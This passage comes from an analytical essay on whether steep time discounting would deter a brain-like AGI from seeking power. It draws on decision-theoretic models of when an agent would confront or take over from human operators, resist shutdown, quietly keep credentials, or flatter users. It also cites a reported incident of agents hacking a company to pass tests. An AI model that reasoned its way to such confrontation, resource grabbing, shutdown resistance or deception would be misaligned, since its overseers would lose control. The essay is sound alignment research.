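A more recent model gives an explicit threshold for impatience. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, imagines an agent that earns a reward r at every step. While humans remain in control, they shut it down with probability p per step, after which it earns nothing. The agent can instead confront them at a one-off cost C, and from the next step onwards it earns r for ever. Confrontation always succeeds. Under these assumptions an agent that is going to confront does best to do so at once, so it only has to compare two totals:

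Cooperate: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Confront: γr / (1 − γ) − C

If confrontation costs nothing, the two are equal when

γ* = (1 − √p) / (1 − p)

which simplifies to 1/(1 + √p). At p = 0.01, γ* is about 0.91, a half-life of about seven steps. A more patient agent confronts and a less patient one cooperates.

A takeover that carries no other penalty can still put the agent off, because the agent earns nothing in the step in which it confronts. At the threshold, a secure stream of rewards starting now would be worth 11r to the agent, and the stream it expects under human control is worth 10r. The difference, r, equals the one step's reward it forfeits by confronting. If it could keep earning while it took over, the agent would prefer to confront at any γ above 0.

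Saklakov also calculates C*, the highest cost at which the agent would still choose confrontation. The examples use a different shutdown risk for each γ, so the table adds figures that use the same risk for every γ, with and without the forfeited reward. Costs are in units of r.

| γ | Half-life | C* in Saklakov's example | C* at p = 0.01 | C* at p = 0.01, nothing forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
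| 0.99 | 69 steps | 48.75 (p = 0.01) | 48.75 | 49.75 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 steps | 3.74 (p = 0.1) | −0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1 step | −0.33 (p = 0.5) | −0.98 | 0.02 |

A negative figure means that the agent would not confront humans even if doing so carried no penalty. The middle row shows how much the agent's choice depends on the operators' behaviour. With γ = 0.9, the agent leaves humans in control at a shutdown risk of 1% per step, but a takeover without penalty becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 1.2%. Saklakov then models the situation as a game in which humans who expect a confrontation try to shut the agent down first. Nervous operators could then raise p enough to provoke the confrontation they fear, if the agent was only just impatient enough to cooperate.

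Saklakov also claims that, for almost all reward functions, a misaligned agent will eventually take control. This claim relies on Turner and colleagues' result on shutdown, which assumes γ = 1. Saklakov's own threshold contradicts the claim for any agent whose γ is below γ*.

### Changing the assumptions

The length of a step is arbitrary, so a threshold of seven steps means little until someone says how long the takeover would interrupt ordinary reward. For a short interruption, the threshold half-life is roughly

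0.69 × √(length of interruption × expected time until shutdown)

If the agent expects to run for 100 days before being shut down, a takeover that interrupts its rewards for a day is worthwhile if its discount half-life is above about seven days. For an hour's interruption, the threshold is about 1.4 days. The approximation is too rough for an interruption of half a year, where the exact threshold is about four months.

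The four-month half-life is far more lenient than the 1.8 days needed to deter a paperclip maximiser from the half-year takeover. This is because Saklakov's agent gains only security and earns the same r per step after the takeover as before. At the seven-step threshold, its secure future is worth 11r and its insecure one 10r, so M is only 1.1. If control also doubled its reward per step, γ* would fall from 0.91 to about 0.50, a half-life of one step. With a 1,000-fold increase, γ* would be about 0.001. The threshold is therefore reassuring only about an agent that would gain little from power except survival.

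By contrast, assuming that the attempt is certain to succeed lowers the threshold. Suppose an attempt fails half the time and failure ends the agent's rewards for good. At p = 0.01 and with no other penalty, the threshold half-life rises from seven steps to about 71. It would still be 68 steps if the agent forfeited no reward during the attempt. An impatient agent cares little about the ordinary risk of shutdown, because most of it lies beyond the agent's horizon, but the risk of a failed takeover is immediate. A 10% chance of failure would deter an agent that forfeits nothing if its half-life were under about seven steps. If the chance of failure were no higher than the ordinary 1% risk of shutdown in a single step, no amount of impatience short of γ = 0 would deter that agent.

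Hyperbolic discounting removes the threshold. An endless series of equal rewards has infinite value to a hyperbolic discounter, but the value is finite if humans may end the series at any step. If a takeover is certain to work, the agent therefore prefers immediate confrontation to permanent cooperation, whatever its k and however much reward it loses by confronting. It does not have to look very far ahead, since with k = 1 per step and p = 0.01, about 160 steps of secure control are worth more to it than everything it expects under human control. An exponential discounter with the same first half-life would not confront.

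The hyperbolic agent might never attempt the takeover, though. If it looks a million steps ahead, postponing the takeover by one step saves it half a reward, while the added risk of shutdown takes away only about an eighth of one. At the next step it faces the same choice and postpones again. This is ordinary procrastination, and an agent that foresaw it would have a reason to commit itself to acting.

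### Resources that grow

In Saklakov's model the agent's reward per step never grows. Money and computing power can, because an agent can use what it has to get more. Suppose its resources double every d days, it values them in proportion to their amount, and its half-life is h days. If it reinvests for t days before using them, their present value is multiplied by

2^(t/d) × 2^(−t/h) = 2^(t(1/d − 1/h))

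The exponent is positive whenever the doubling time d is shorter than the half-life h, which is the growth condition mentioned earlier. The table shows how a 30-day wait changes present value for an agent with a one-week half-life.

| Resources double every | Present value multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Day | 55 million (about 2^26) |
| 5 days | 3.3 |
| 7 days | 1 |
| 14 days | 0.23 |
| Year | 0.05 |

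An agent with a discounting half-life of a week would be far more impatient than the average human, whose half-life is 2.4 years. Whether this limits accumulation depends on what the agent can invest in. It would not wait for ordinary returns on shares, but if it had found a way to double its computing power every day, it would spend nothing until growth slowed to one doubling a week. After 30 days of doubling, it would have about a billion times as much computing power as it started with. An agent that could sell its future gains might not need to wait for them.

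A designer who relies on the growth condition needs an upper bound on how fast an AGI could grow its resources. Human investment returns are a poor guide, since an AGI might copy itself, take over badly defended computers, or do a week's paid work in an hour. Such growth can't last forever, but it only has to last until the agent is hard to control.

Diminishing returns limit power-seeking here, as they did with one-off prizes. Under square-root utility, resources must quadruple for utility to double, so the agent reinvests only if its resources double in less than half its discounting half-life. Under logarithmic utility, an agent that plans to use everything in one go will wait at most about 1.4 half-lives, however fast the growth. For the agent in the table, that is ten days, which is still long enough to multiply its resources a thousandfold if they double daily.

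A hyperbolic discounter with linear utility behaves differently because its discount rate falls as the delay grows. Suppose it values a reward one day away half as much as an immediate one, and its resources double every ten days. It would rather use them now than wait less than about 59 days, but any longer wait is better than using them now, and waiting longer keeps getting better for as long as the growth continues. An exponential discounter whose valuation of a reward halves with each day of delay would never invest at that growth rate.

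### Power that costs almost nothing

Every deterrent discussed so far depends on the agent giving something up. An agent would have to give up a good deal to seize control of a country, but very little to do much of what counts as power-seeking. During an ordinary task, an AGI might keep a password it had come across, ask for a larger budget than it needed or leave a copy of its work on another machine.

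Suppose an AGI with a half-life of one day can spend one second copying credentials that will later save it a day's work. The time saved is 86,400 times the time spent, or about 16 doublings, so by the break-even formula the copying is worthwhile even if the credentials become useful only 16 days later. If copying them took a minute, the limit would still be more than ten days. Both horizons are short, but the AGI would gain many small advantages within them, and some might last much longer than the reason for acquiring them.

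Steep discounting can remove a reason for an AGI to acquire power, but it doesn't give the AGI a reason to avoid power. With a half-life of one hour, a benefit a month away has a weight of about 10^−217. An ideal agent would still accept that benefit if it had to give up nothing to get it. In any real system, such a small difference would be too small to matter amid the noise, and something else, such as habit or an innate drive, would determine the choice.

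Some power is also useful within the task at hand, so the agent has no long wait to discount. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days hacking the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were trying to pass cybersecurity tests, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Discounting could remove such a motive only if the half-life were too short for the task itself.

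### From theorems to behaviour

Researchers disagree about whether any of this mathematics predicts what a real AGI would do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power might help with many goals, that many agents might therefore pursue it, and that they might pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, which he thinks the theorems do not establish.

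Thorstad's first objection is that Turner and colleagues' results suggest an agent would resist shutdown, but don't explain why it would try to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown matters if the agent is already trying to do so. An agent may also be able to keep its own options open without taking options away from people. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that getting rid of humans could even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

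The second objection applies the theorems to a case where the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of the options available elsewhere, and the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If that is right, adding Dreamland is an easy way to make AI safe. But if a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

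Thorstad's third objection is that shuffling an agent's rewards reveals little about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't show he could easily have become a robber. Training and learning make some reward functions far more likely than others, and Turner and colleagues' model includes neither.

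I find the second and third objections persuasive against any argument that rests on counting reward functions, including one that concludes impatience makes an agent safe. The Pac-Man comparison, one reward function in three against one in a thousand, is such a count, so we can't infer from it how likely an impatient AGI would be to accept shutdown.

Saklakov's threshold and the growth condition start from an agent with known rewards and compare totals, so they don't depend on such counts. But they do assume that the agent has no objection to harming people, and Thorstad doubts that training would produce such an agent. Part of his evidence is that language models show good moral understanding and recognise when an instruction should not be followed regardless of the consequences. That evidence may not carry over to a brain-like AGI, whose goals would develop from innate rewards and experience.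 In reply to a similar argument, Turner also says that an AI may well know what people want without being motivated to do it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a weaker claim without relying on discounted sums of reward. He represents choices as decision trees that end in outcomes, and an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over those outcomes. If one position offers every distribution that another does and more, no agent that maximises expected utility does worse by choosing the first. If the first position also widens the range in every direction, every such agent strictly prefers it unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes.

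These two results hold for each utility function separately, so Thorstad's objections to counting do not apply to them. They also hold for impatient agents, whose utility functions give low values to outcomes with late rewards. They support the point about easily acquired power, since taking an option that is available immediately and requires no sacrifice does not make even an impatient agent worse off. But power in Tarsney's sense need not disadvantage anyone else. In his example, friends ordering pizza are so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the order.

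Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney finds that in these cases no general ranking by power can predict what an agent will choose without information about its goals. Suppose an agent can have either the ability to rule out any one outcome or the ability to make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster will prefer the first, while an agent that wants only one thing will prefer the second.

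Delay creates a trade-off of this kind. An impatient agent treats a reward today and the same reward next month as different outcomes. If gaining power takes a month, the agent loses rewards it could have had during that month, so the new position no longer offers everything the old one did. We then can't determine from Tarsney's results which position the agent will choose, so we need the break-even calculation.

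He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Most of them would be tempted unless the downsides were very large or their prospects without it were already very good. The longer the wait, the more discounting reduces the temptation. Absolute power ten half-lives away is worth about a thousandth of the best possible outcome, and an agent with a ceiling on its utility could probably do better by continuing to work under human control. Absolute power one half-life away is still worth half as much as the best possible outcome, so an agent that expected less than that under human control would prefer to take over.

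## Why impatient people and animals still seek wealth and rank

If impatience restrains the pursuit of resources, impatient people should end up with fewer of them, and on average they do. *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) used choices with real money at stake to measure how steeply a large sample of middle-aged Danes discounted, and compared the results with official records of their wealth. Patient people ranked higher in the wealth distribution. The researchers describe the association as large, and it was stable over time and held throughout the distribution, so a few very rich or very poor people don't explain it.

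Poverty might make people impatient, since someone short of cash has a good reason to take a smaller sum today. Epper and colleagues therefore adjusted for credit constraints, education, income, school grades, initial wealth, parents' wealth and attitudes to risk, and the association between patience and wealth remained large. The University of Copenhagen's *Patient people are wealthier* reports the same association using a survey measure of patience from three decades earlier, when the participants were about twenty. The suggested mechanism is that patient people save more. Some unmeasured trait could still make people both patient and wealthy, but the early survey makes it less likely that wealth in middle age produced the patience.

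Patience is also linked to outcomes other than wealth. *The Future is Less Concrete than the Present* (Lee, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier studies in which patience measured in the laboratory predicted educational attainment, personal finances and drug and alcohol abuse.

This gives the impatience proposal limited support. Wealth rank is relative, so somebody has to be near the bottom even if everyone accumulates wealth. The Danes' patience also varied only within the human range, whereas deterring a takeover might require a half-life hundreds of times shorter than the human average. Discounting should affect saving more than most other ways of gaining power, because saving means giving up something now for something later. People can gain a reputation, an office or a following without postponing anything they enjoy.

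Measured discount rates also imply that people would save far less than they do. The pooled experiments give an average rate of 33% a year. If each doubling of a person's spending adds the same benefit (logarithmic utility) and the person can borrow and save freely at 5% interest, the best plan is to multiply spending by 1.05/1.33 every year, a cut of about 21%. Someone who followed this plan from age 35 would be spending less than a thousandth as much at 65. Borrowing limits and compulsory pension contributions prevent some of this, but few people would even want to live that way. The experiments seem to measure something narrower than how people plan their lives.

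### Rewards along the way

In one of the datasets that Lee and colleagues used, 166 people chose between $20 today and a larger sum later, such as $30 in a week. Someone who takes the $20 today may not spend it or enjoy it for a month, and in many studies the sums are hypothetical. Most importantly, a person who chooses to wait has nothing to do in the meantime and no progress to notice, and nobody is likely to admire them for waiting. Someone training for a profession, by contrast, spends years on work that may be interesting in itself, and gets marks, titles and congratulations along the way.

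Byrnes thinks such early rewards explain most long-range ambition. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he gives the example of an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in 15 years and takes a chemistry class now. He argues that reinforcement learning with a discount factor very close to 1 can't explain this, because the student has never become a doctor and so has no such reward to learn from. Something must make the class attractive now, and he thinks it is almost always what he calls Approval Reward.

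Approval Reward is Byrnes's name for an innate signal that makes it pleasant when friends or people we admire feel good about us, and unpleasant when they feel bad about us. *Social drives 2: “Approval Reward”, from norm-enforcement to status-seeking* (2025) traces several familiar motives to this signal, including wanting credit, following social norms and seeking prestige, the kind of status that comes from being liked or admired. Just imagining a friend's admiration immediately produces a fainter version of the same reward, which we sometimes call pride. Byrnes guesses that many people imagine such admiration thousands of times a day, often without noticing.

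In his own example, he has a strong urge to reread a blog post after someone important to him compliments it. He now thinks that as he rereads, he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. An ambitious student could get the same kind of reward from picturing her family at her graduation. The graduation is years away, but the pleasure of imagining it is immediate, so steep discounting would not reduce it.

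Byrnes applies the same reasoning to someone saving to buy a car in three months. Going without things is unpleasant, but the saver also feels proud of the plan and perhaps enjoys telling friends how it is going. Byrnes thinks these pleasures outweigh the unpleasantness from the start, so saving isn't really a sacrifice now for a benefit later.

He concludes that the discount factor is irrelevant to plans like the student's. This is true only if pride and approval fully make up for the enjoyment she loses by working. Suppose that training to be a doctor loses her 1 unit of enjoyment a year for 15 years, and that she discounts at 33% a year. With no reward along the way, qualifying would have to be worth about 250 units on the day she qualified. If pride and approval made up for 90% of each year's loss, it would have to be worth only about 25. If they made up for all of it, she would keep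 going even if qualifying were worth nothing, and so would a student for whom rewards lost half their value with each day of delay. Early reward therefore reduces the effect of discounting, but removes it completely only when each stage of the work is worth doing for its own sake.

The evidence for Byrnes's account is mostly introspection and everyday observation. He proposes that a small circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces Approval Reward, but neuroscientists have not identified the cells. He also points to earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate the money. According to Byrnes, most people who hear of it assume that the donor really wants the perks and status, because they find it hard to believe that anyone would carry out a long plan that brings no approval. Their assumption is only indirect evidence about what drives the donor.

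One commenter objected that if Approval Reward can explain saving for a car, it can be stretched to cover almost anything, and asked what it predicts that a rival theory would not. This is a fair criticism of the claim that approval is the main motive. One could test that claim by comparing plans that people have announced to friends with equally attractive plans they keep secret, though imagined approval would blur the comparison. The argument about discounting requires only that people find some reward in the early stages of a long project, whether from approval, curiosity or enjoyment of the work. The link between pride and rank also has independent support in *Pride* (Tracy, Mercadante and Hohm, 2023), which describes pride as the emotional foundation of attaining social rank.

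### Picturing the future

A planner's discounting might also depend on how well it imagines what it is waiting for. If so, people who plan more should be more patient. Solway, Lohrenz and Montague (2017) tested this with 168 people in *Simulating future value in intertemporal choice*. Each person chose between money now and more money later, and played a game that distinguishes planning from habit.

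In the game, players first choose between two images. Each image usually leads to its own pair of further images, but occasionally leads to the other image's pair. The player then picks from that pair and may win a reward. When a first choice leads to the less likely pair and the player wins there, a player who acts from habit repeats the first choice because a reward followed it, while a player who plans switches because the other first image leads to that pair more often. The pattern of repeats and switches shows how much each person relies on planning.

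Solway and colleagues analysed the results in 24 ways and found no evidence that people who planned more discounted less. The larger of the two groups did the tasks between one day and almost two years apart, which could have hidden a relationship. But people's discounting is fairly stable over such periods, and the 51 people who did both tasks on the same day showed no relationship either.

This counts somewhat against the worry, drawn from Gabaix and Laibson's model, that an AGI would become more patient simply by becoming a better planner. In that model, patient agents look impatient because they forecast badly. Still, looking two steps ahead in a game is very different from forecasting the results of a year's work, and people probably differ from one another in this ability much less than they would from a very capable AGI.

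In other experiments, cited by Solway and colleagues, instructions to think about future events made participants more patient. Solway and colleagues suggest that the instructions have this effect because people may normally choose between sooner and later rewards without imagining the future. If an AGI worked in a similar way, it might seem impatient when a tester offered it quick choices between small rewards, but act much more patiently on a plan that it had spent hours working out in detail.

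Lee and colleagues looked for a related effect in brain scans. They trained a decoder on scans of 24 people imagining future scenarios, some concrete and some abstract. On people outside the training set, it ranked a concrete scenario above an abstract one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They then applied it to scans of people valuing delayed money. In one experiment, people stated how much money now would be as good as $75 after a delay of between two weeks and a year. The decoder's concreteness scores for their thoughts were lower when the delay was longer.

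This finding fits the idea that distant rewards seem less valuable partly because people picture them vaguely, but it doesn't establish it, because the decoder is only modestly accurate and the researchers did not change how concretely anyone was thinking. If the idea is right, some human impatience comes from a weakness of imagination that an AGI need not share. A designer who copied the brain's learning algorithms and expected human levels of impatience might get less.

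People also seem to give extra weight to the consequences that would come soon after a reward, even when the reward itself is in the future. *The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards* (2025), a review of research on how brains form and pursue distant goals, describes an experiment in which people chose between 24 cookies and a fashionable bag, either of which would arrive later. It reports that thinking about feeling sick soon after eating the cookies put people off them more than thinking about diabetes or heart disease, although those are far worse.

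### Hoarding food and competing for rank

Animals are a harder test, because they are less likely to have life plans. Squirrels bury nuts in autumn and eat them in winter. If squirrels discounted as steeply as the rats in the lever experiment, an exponential curve would give a nut 100 days away a weight of (1/2)^720,000. The rats' hyperbolic curve would give it a weight of about one in 700,000, which is still far too little to justify burying it. A squirrel would have to be vastly more patient than a rat to store food in order to eat it in winter.

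A squirrel in its first autumn has also never lived through a winter, so it can't have learned what stored nuts are good for. Byrnes's simpler explanation is that the squirrel's brainstem innately rewards burying nuts. Squirrels that stored food presumably survived more winters and passed on the tendency, so no squirrel needs to know about winter. In *What's your take on why Approval Reward was selected for in the first place*, a discussion of Byrnes's work, a contributor says more generally that humans and animals do many of the things an ideal planner would do as a means to an end, but for other reasons.

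Some food-storing birds may look ahead to some extent, but we can't tell from hoarding alone whether an animal is acting on foresight or for an immediate reward. To test this, an experimenter could remove an animal's stores every evening. If the animal kept hoarding at the same rate after many losses, it probably wouldn't be doing so for an expected meal. We should also be careful about comparing hoarding with laboratory discounting, since a squirrel burying a nut may not be choosing between now and later at all.

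Competition for rank is similar. A monkey that challenges a rival risks injury now and, if it wins, may get better access to food and mates for months or years. Some benefits are immediate, since the winner of a fight over food gets to eat it. An innate reward for making a rival back down would add another immediate motive. Byrnes suspects that people have something like this, a "drive to feel feared", which leads them to seek dominance, meaning status based on fear. He thinks this drive is separate from Approval Reward but says he hasn't thought about it much.

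Foresight and immediate signals can also work together. The review of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and reward, describes recordings from monkeys that could spend a reward now or save towards a distant one over a series of choices. Before the monkeys began, some amygdala neurons responded to the value of the goal and others to the number of steps it would take. As the monkeys saved, other neurons tracked their progress. Many of these signals appeared only when the monkey had chosen the goal for itself.

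The recordings show that a primate brain tracks how far it has come towards a goal, and an early reward could be based on that information. They don't show that monkeys find progress rewarding in itself, which Byrnes's account would need. The same review recommends dividing distant goals into smaller ones to help people who give up too soon. In an impatient AGI, this technique would weaken steep discounting as a safeguard, because a long plan divided into short stages, each satisfying to complete, no longer requires much patience.

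### Power as a means and power as a reward

In most of the calculations so far, power was valuable only for what an agent could do with it later. People and animals also seem to enjoy some kinds of power for their own sake. Suppose that gaining some influence costs an agent c now, gives it an immediate reward r, and brings a benefit B after a delay D. The agent goes ahead if

r + γ^D × B > c

Impatience reduces only the term that contains γ. As γ approaches 0, the condition becomes r > c, so an agent that enjoys gaining influence more than it minds the effort will still seek it.

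Suppose an AGI with a discounting half-life of one day could spend 1 unit of effort to get control of another team's servers, worth 1,000 units to it in 30 days. Those 1,000 units are worth about a millionth of a unit now, so it would not bother. If getting control were itself worth 2 units to the AGI, it would take the servers however steeply it discounted the later benefit.

Impatience can even make this kind of power-seeking more common by making the alternatives less attractive. An AGI might choose between impressing its users today, for a reward of 1, and finishing careful work that will bring it a reward of 5 in ten days. It will do the careful work only if its discounting half-life is longer than about 4.3 days. A more impatient AGI will try to impress its users instead. A designer who used steep discounting to remove the AGI's long-range reason to seek influence would then have strengthened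 its short-range reason.

An agent needs no patience to climb in rank if every small gain brings a reward. If only the highest position is rewarding, the break-even calculation applies as it would to any other delayed reward. Approval seems to bring rewards along the way, because there is nearly always someone to impress today.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether people seek prestige for itself or as a means to something else. A commenter on Byrnes's work argued that people are ruthless power-seekers, and that others miss this because they have a naive idea of what effective power-seeking looks like. On that view, much human kindness is just good strategy. Byrnes thinks people mostly want prestige for itself, but he accepts that they can also seek it as a means.

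Researchers could use discounting to tell the two motives apart in an AGI. They could let it acquire permissions or computing time that it could not use until some later date, and vary that date. If it wanted these resources only for their use, a longer wait should make it less willing to work for them. If it worked just as hard whatever the date, it would probably have come to find acquisition itself rewarding, and a shorter half-life would not help much. The experiment would work only if the AGI believed what researchers told it about the date.

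### Which drives a designer might copy

Programmers of a brain-like AGI would write its innate rewards, so they could try to leave out the ones that make power enjoyable. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers which rewards to include, though he presents his ideas as tentative. The table lists some of the human drives he discusses.

| Drive | What is rewarding as it happens | Suggested treatment in an AGI |
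|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | A friend's happiness | Include, but not so strongly that it overwhelms the rest |
| Approval Reward | Approval from friends or people one admires | Include in some form |
| Schadenfreude Reward | An enemy's suffering | Leave out |
| Provocation Reward | Provoking an enemy | Leave out |
| Drive to feel feared | Other people's fear | No apparent use |
| Aversion to confusion | Coming to understand something | Include |

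Leaving out the spiteful drives might make an AGI worse at understanding people. Byrnes thinks that people understand one another's emotions partly by briefly feeling them, which an AGI could not do for a major human emotion it lacked. He suggests that an AGI might need such drives at very low levels, perhaps only during training.

Approval Reward is the difficult case because, in Byrnes's account, it produces both status-seeking and pride in being honest or helpful. He lists status-seeking among the human traits that an AGI probably shouldn't have, but a designer can't simply delete it and keep the pride. Byrnes also takes seriously the argument that a superintelligence that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more. Steep discounting might make that plan too slow to be worthwhile, but it would not stop the AGI from flattering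 or deceiving people today, which may be the quickest way to get approval.

His preferred solution is to influence what the AGI takes pride in. A person who innately loves wine may come to admire other wine lovers and then take pride in being one. Similarly, he hopes that an AGI with a strong innate dislike of confusion would come to take pride in finding out the truth and sharing it honestly. He admits that the mechanism is hazy and that he expects the plan to fail, though he thinks the alternatives are worse. The plan could also lead even an impatient AGI to seek resources. If understanding something is immediately rewarding, getting the data and computing power that make it possible may soon become rewarding too. An AGI that could solve puzzles faster with more computing power would have a reason to want more within minutes, and discounting future rewards with a half-life of an hour would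 do little to weaken that reason.

### An AGI without a status drive

A supporter of the impatience proposal can reply that none of this applies to an AGI with no drive for status. People pursue ambitions for decades because they enjoy approval along the way, so an impatient agent without that enjoyment should give up long projects. The reply's main premise comes from Byrnes, who expects a brain-like AGI to have no Approval Reward unless programmers put it there, and says that nobody yet knows how to do so.

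This reply deals with the human counterexample fairly well. If an impatient agent has no innate reward for rank, the simplest reason to expect it to seek power disappears, and it would want power only as a means to other ends. Byrnes expects an AGI of this kind to act mainly on preferences about the future. He thinks this makes it more dangerous than a person, but it also makes discounting more relevant, because discounting weakens those preferences.

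People with little Approval Reward are the nearest human comparison. Byrnes thinks this describes many sociopaths. When a commenter asked why they often seek dominance or prestige anyway, he answered that dominance comes mainly from a different drive, which may be strong in some sociopaths and weak in others, and that prestige can be useful for other purposes. Another commenter pointed to sociopaths' laziness and impulsivity, which fits the reply better. These are impressions, not data, and sociopaths have ordinary human appetites and perhaps a drive to feel feared, all of which an AGI could lack.

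Even if the reward function leaves out status, the AGI may still learn to want it. The AGI could come to value influence or a large budget because these had led to rewards before. Many people seem to value money this way, although no one is born wanting banknotes. An AGI that had often finished tasks sooner after getting more computing power could come to like the prospect of getting more, even when it had no use for it. Programmers would have to watch for this during training.

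The reply would also mean giving up a useful source of motivation. Approval along the way is how an impatient person finishes a medical degree. Designers who wanted an impatient AGI to do month-long tasks could reward it for each day's progress, and human approval would be a natural source of that reward. The AGI would then have a reason to gain influence over whoever gives the approval, and it could benefit from that influence the same day.

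Byrnes faces a version of this problem in his own plan. He writes that an AGI that cares too much about the future will try to escape control, and that one that cares too little won't concentrate on what is important. He tentatively thinks a balance is possible, because some people seem to have found one. But if he is right about the medical student, those people's balance comes mainly from what they enjoy and take pride in while they work, rather than from their discount factors. An AGI with the same discount factor but different drives could therefore behave quite differently.

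## How impatient people build institutions that last decades

Pride and approval can keep one person working for years, but an institution can keep a project going for longer than anyone's career. Most of the people in it don't need to care how the project ends, because the institution pays them soon after they do each part of the work.

Suppose a project needs 600 months of work and produces nothing until it is finished, fifty years later. People take turns working on it, one month each. Each worker counts the month's effort as a loss of 1 unit and receives a wage worth 3 units at the end of the month. Even workers who halve the value of a reward for each month of delay will agree to this, because on the first day the wage is worth 1.5 units to them. The first worker multiplies the value of the finished project by 2^−600, so it plays no part in the decision.

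Deadlines and promotions also bring rewards closer. A deadline attaches praise or a penalty to this month's part of the work, and a promotion brings higher pay and status within a few years. Rules and succession keep the work directed at the founders' aim when people leave. A replacement gets the same instructions and wage, and doesn't have to share that aim as long as following the instructions pays.

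Someone still has to provide the 1,800 units of wages, most of them long before the project produces anything. That could be a patient sponsor, a government with tax revenue, or a series of investors who each expect to get their money out early.

### The Dutch East India Company

The Dutch East India Company was founded in 1602 to trade with Asia using investors' money. Before then, merchants usually pooled their money for a single voyage and settled the accounts when it was over, the historian Maarten Prak told Euronews (2025). *The world's first stock exchange* (Petram, 2011) describes how the Dutch Republic's States General instead gave the company a charter for 21 years, with a settlement of accounts due after ten. In Amsterdam alone, 1,143 investors subscribed about 3.7 million guilders. The ten-year settlement never took place, the States General extended the charter when it ran out,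 and the capital stayed in the company for almost two centuries.

No investor could wait that long, but investors could transfer their shares under a provision on the first page of the subscription book. Trading began almost as soon as the subscription closed. Leiden Special Collections Blog's *The world's oldest share certificates* describes one investor, Jan Brouwer, who acquired a 6,000-guilder share in August 1604, probably from someone who had held it for a day. He paid the last of twelve instalments in November 1606 and received pepper worth 1,350 guilders about three years later, or nearer four by Petram's dates for the dividends. The table shows who received what.

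| Who | What they received | When | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | A percentage of the spending on fitting out fleets | With each fleet, whatever its cargo later fetched | The company |
| Bookkeeper | A fee of 0.60 guilders | At each share transfer | The traders |
| Shareholders who stayed | 162.5% of their share's nominal value, in spices or cash | Between 1610 and 1618 | The company |
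| Shareholders who sold | The market price | When they found a buyer | The next shareholder |

According to hart.amsterdam's *The birth of the stock market*, a share in the Dutch East India Company was worth five times its nominal value by the end of the seventeenth century. In 1691 a trader named Rodrigo Dias Henriques was dealing in the shares for a client and settling every transaction within two weeks. The company was then 89 years old, and people trading for gains within two weeks helped make its shares easy to sell.

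Shareholders owned the company but had no vote on its new directors, whom the existing directors nominated (DeSeve, 2024). This kept the company running, but not necessarily as its investors wanted. In 1609, shareholders complained that it should concentrate on profitable trade instead of spending heavily on war. Directors also had a reason to spend, because they were paid a share of expenditure. Isaac le Maire, a founding director, resigned in 1605, probably after failing to account for what he had spent on a fleet.

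Institutions that run on short-term payments tend to keep doing whatever those payments reward. The same problem arises with AI agents. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which treats a long-lived AI agent as an employee of one person, warns that a pay scheme has to limit both the gaming of performance measures and the agent's incentive to preserve itself.

Nobody designed the Dutch East India Company to last two centuries. Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2013), in *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation*, conclude that its new corporate form owed less to foresight than to piecemeal repairs of design flaws. A lasting concentration of power can therefore grow out of a series of short-term decisions. That is some reason to worry about impatient AGIs working together, though the outcome of such a process is much harder to steer than the outcome of a plan.

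### Binding later choices

Contracts help keep a project going when the people in it would prefer to stop. Subscribers to the Dutch East India Company promised their money in 1602 and paid in instalments until 1606. Petram reports that share transfers peaked when instalments fell due, partly because some subscribers couldn't pay. These subscribers sold their shares to people who could, so the company still got its capital.

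Individuals can also bind themselves. A worker who wants to save but expects to spend everything on payday can agree now to deductions from next year's wages. Such agreements appeal to hyperbolic discounters, whose preferences change as a reward comes closer. Suppose an agent with k = 1 per day can take 1 unit on day 10 or wait until day 14 for 3 units. Today those options are worth 0.09 and 0.20, but on day 10 it will prefer the single unit. The agent would give up as much as 0.11 units today for a contract that forced it to wait.

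An exponential discounter with a half-life of one day would not sign that contract, because it prefers the single unit on both dates. Commitment therefore helps a hyperbolic AGI carry out long plans but does not help an exponential one. Miller and Yampolskiy, in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that an AGI whose preferences change over time might try to constrain its future self.

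An exponential discounter would readily sign a contract that rewards it now for work later. With a half-life of one day, 100 units of effort ten days from now count as only about 0.1 units today, so the AGI would promise that effort for 1 unit of reward now. On the tenth day, it would want to break the promise. To enforce it, the other party would need a way to impose an immediate penalty worth more than 100 units.

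### Fisher's separation theorem

A market can make an owner's impatience irrelevant to which investment they choose. In *The Theory of Interest*, Fisher (1930) separates two decisions that people usually make together: which investment to choose and when to enjoy the income. If people can borrow, lend, buy and sell freely at a single interest rate, they should choose the investment worth most at that rate, however impatient they are, because they can borrow against it or sell it when they want the money. Economists call this Fisher's separation theorem.

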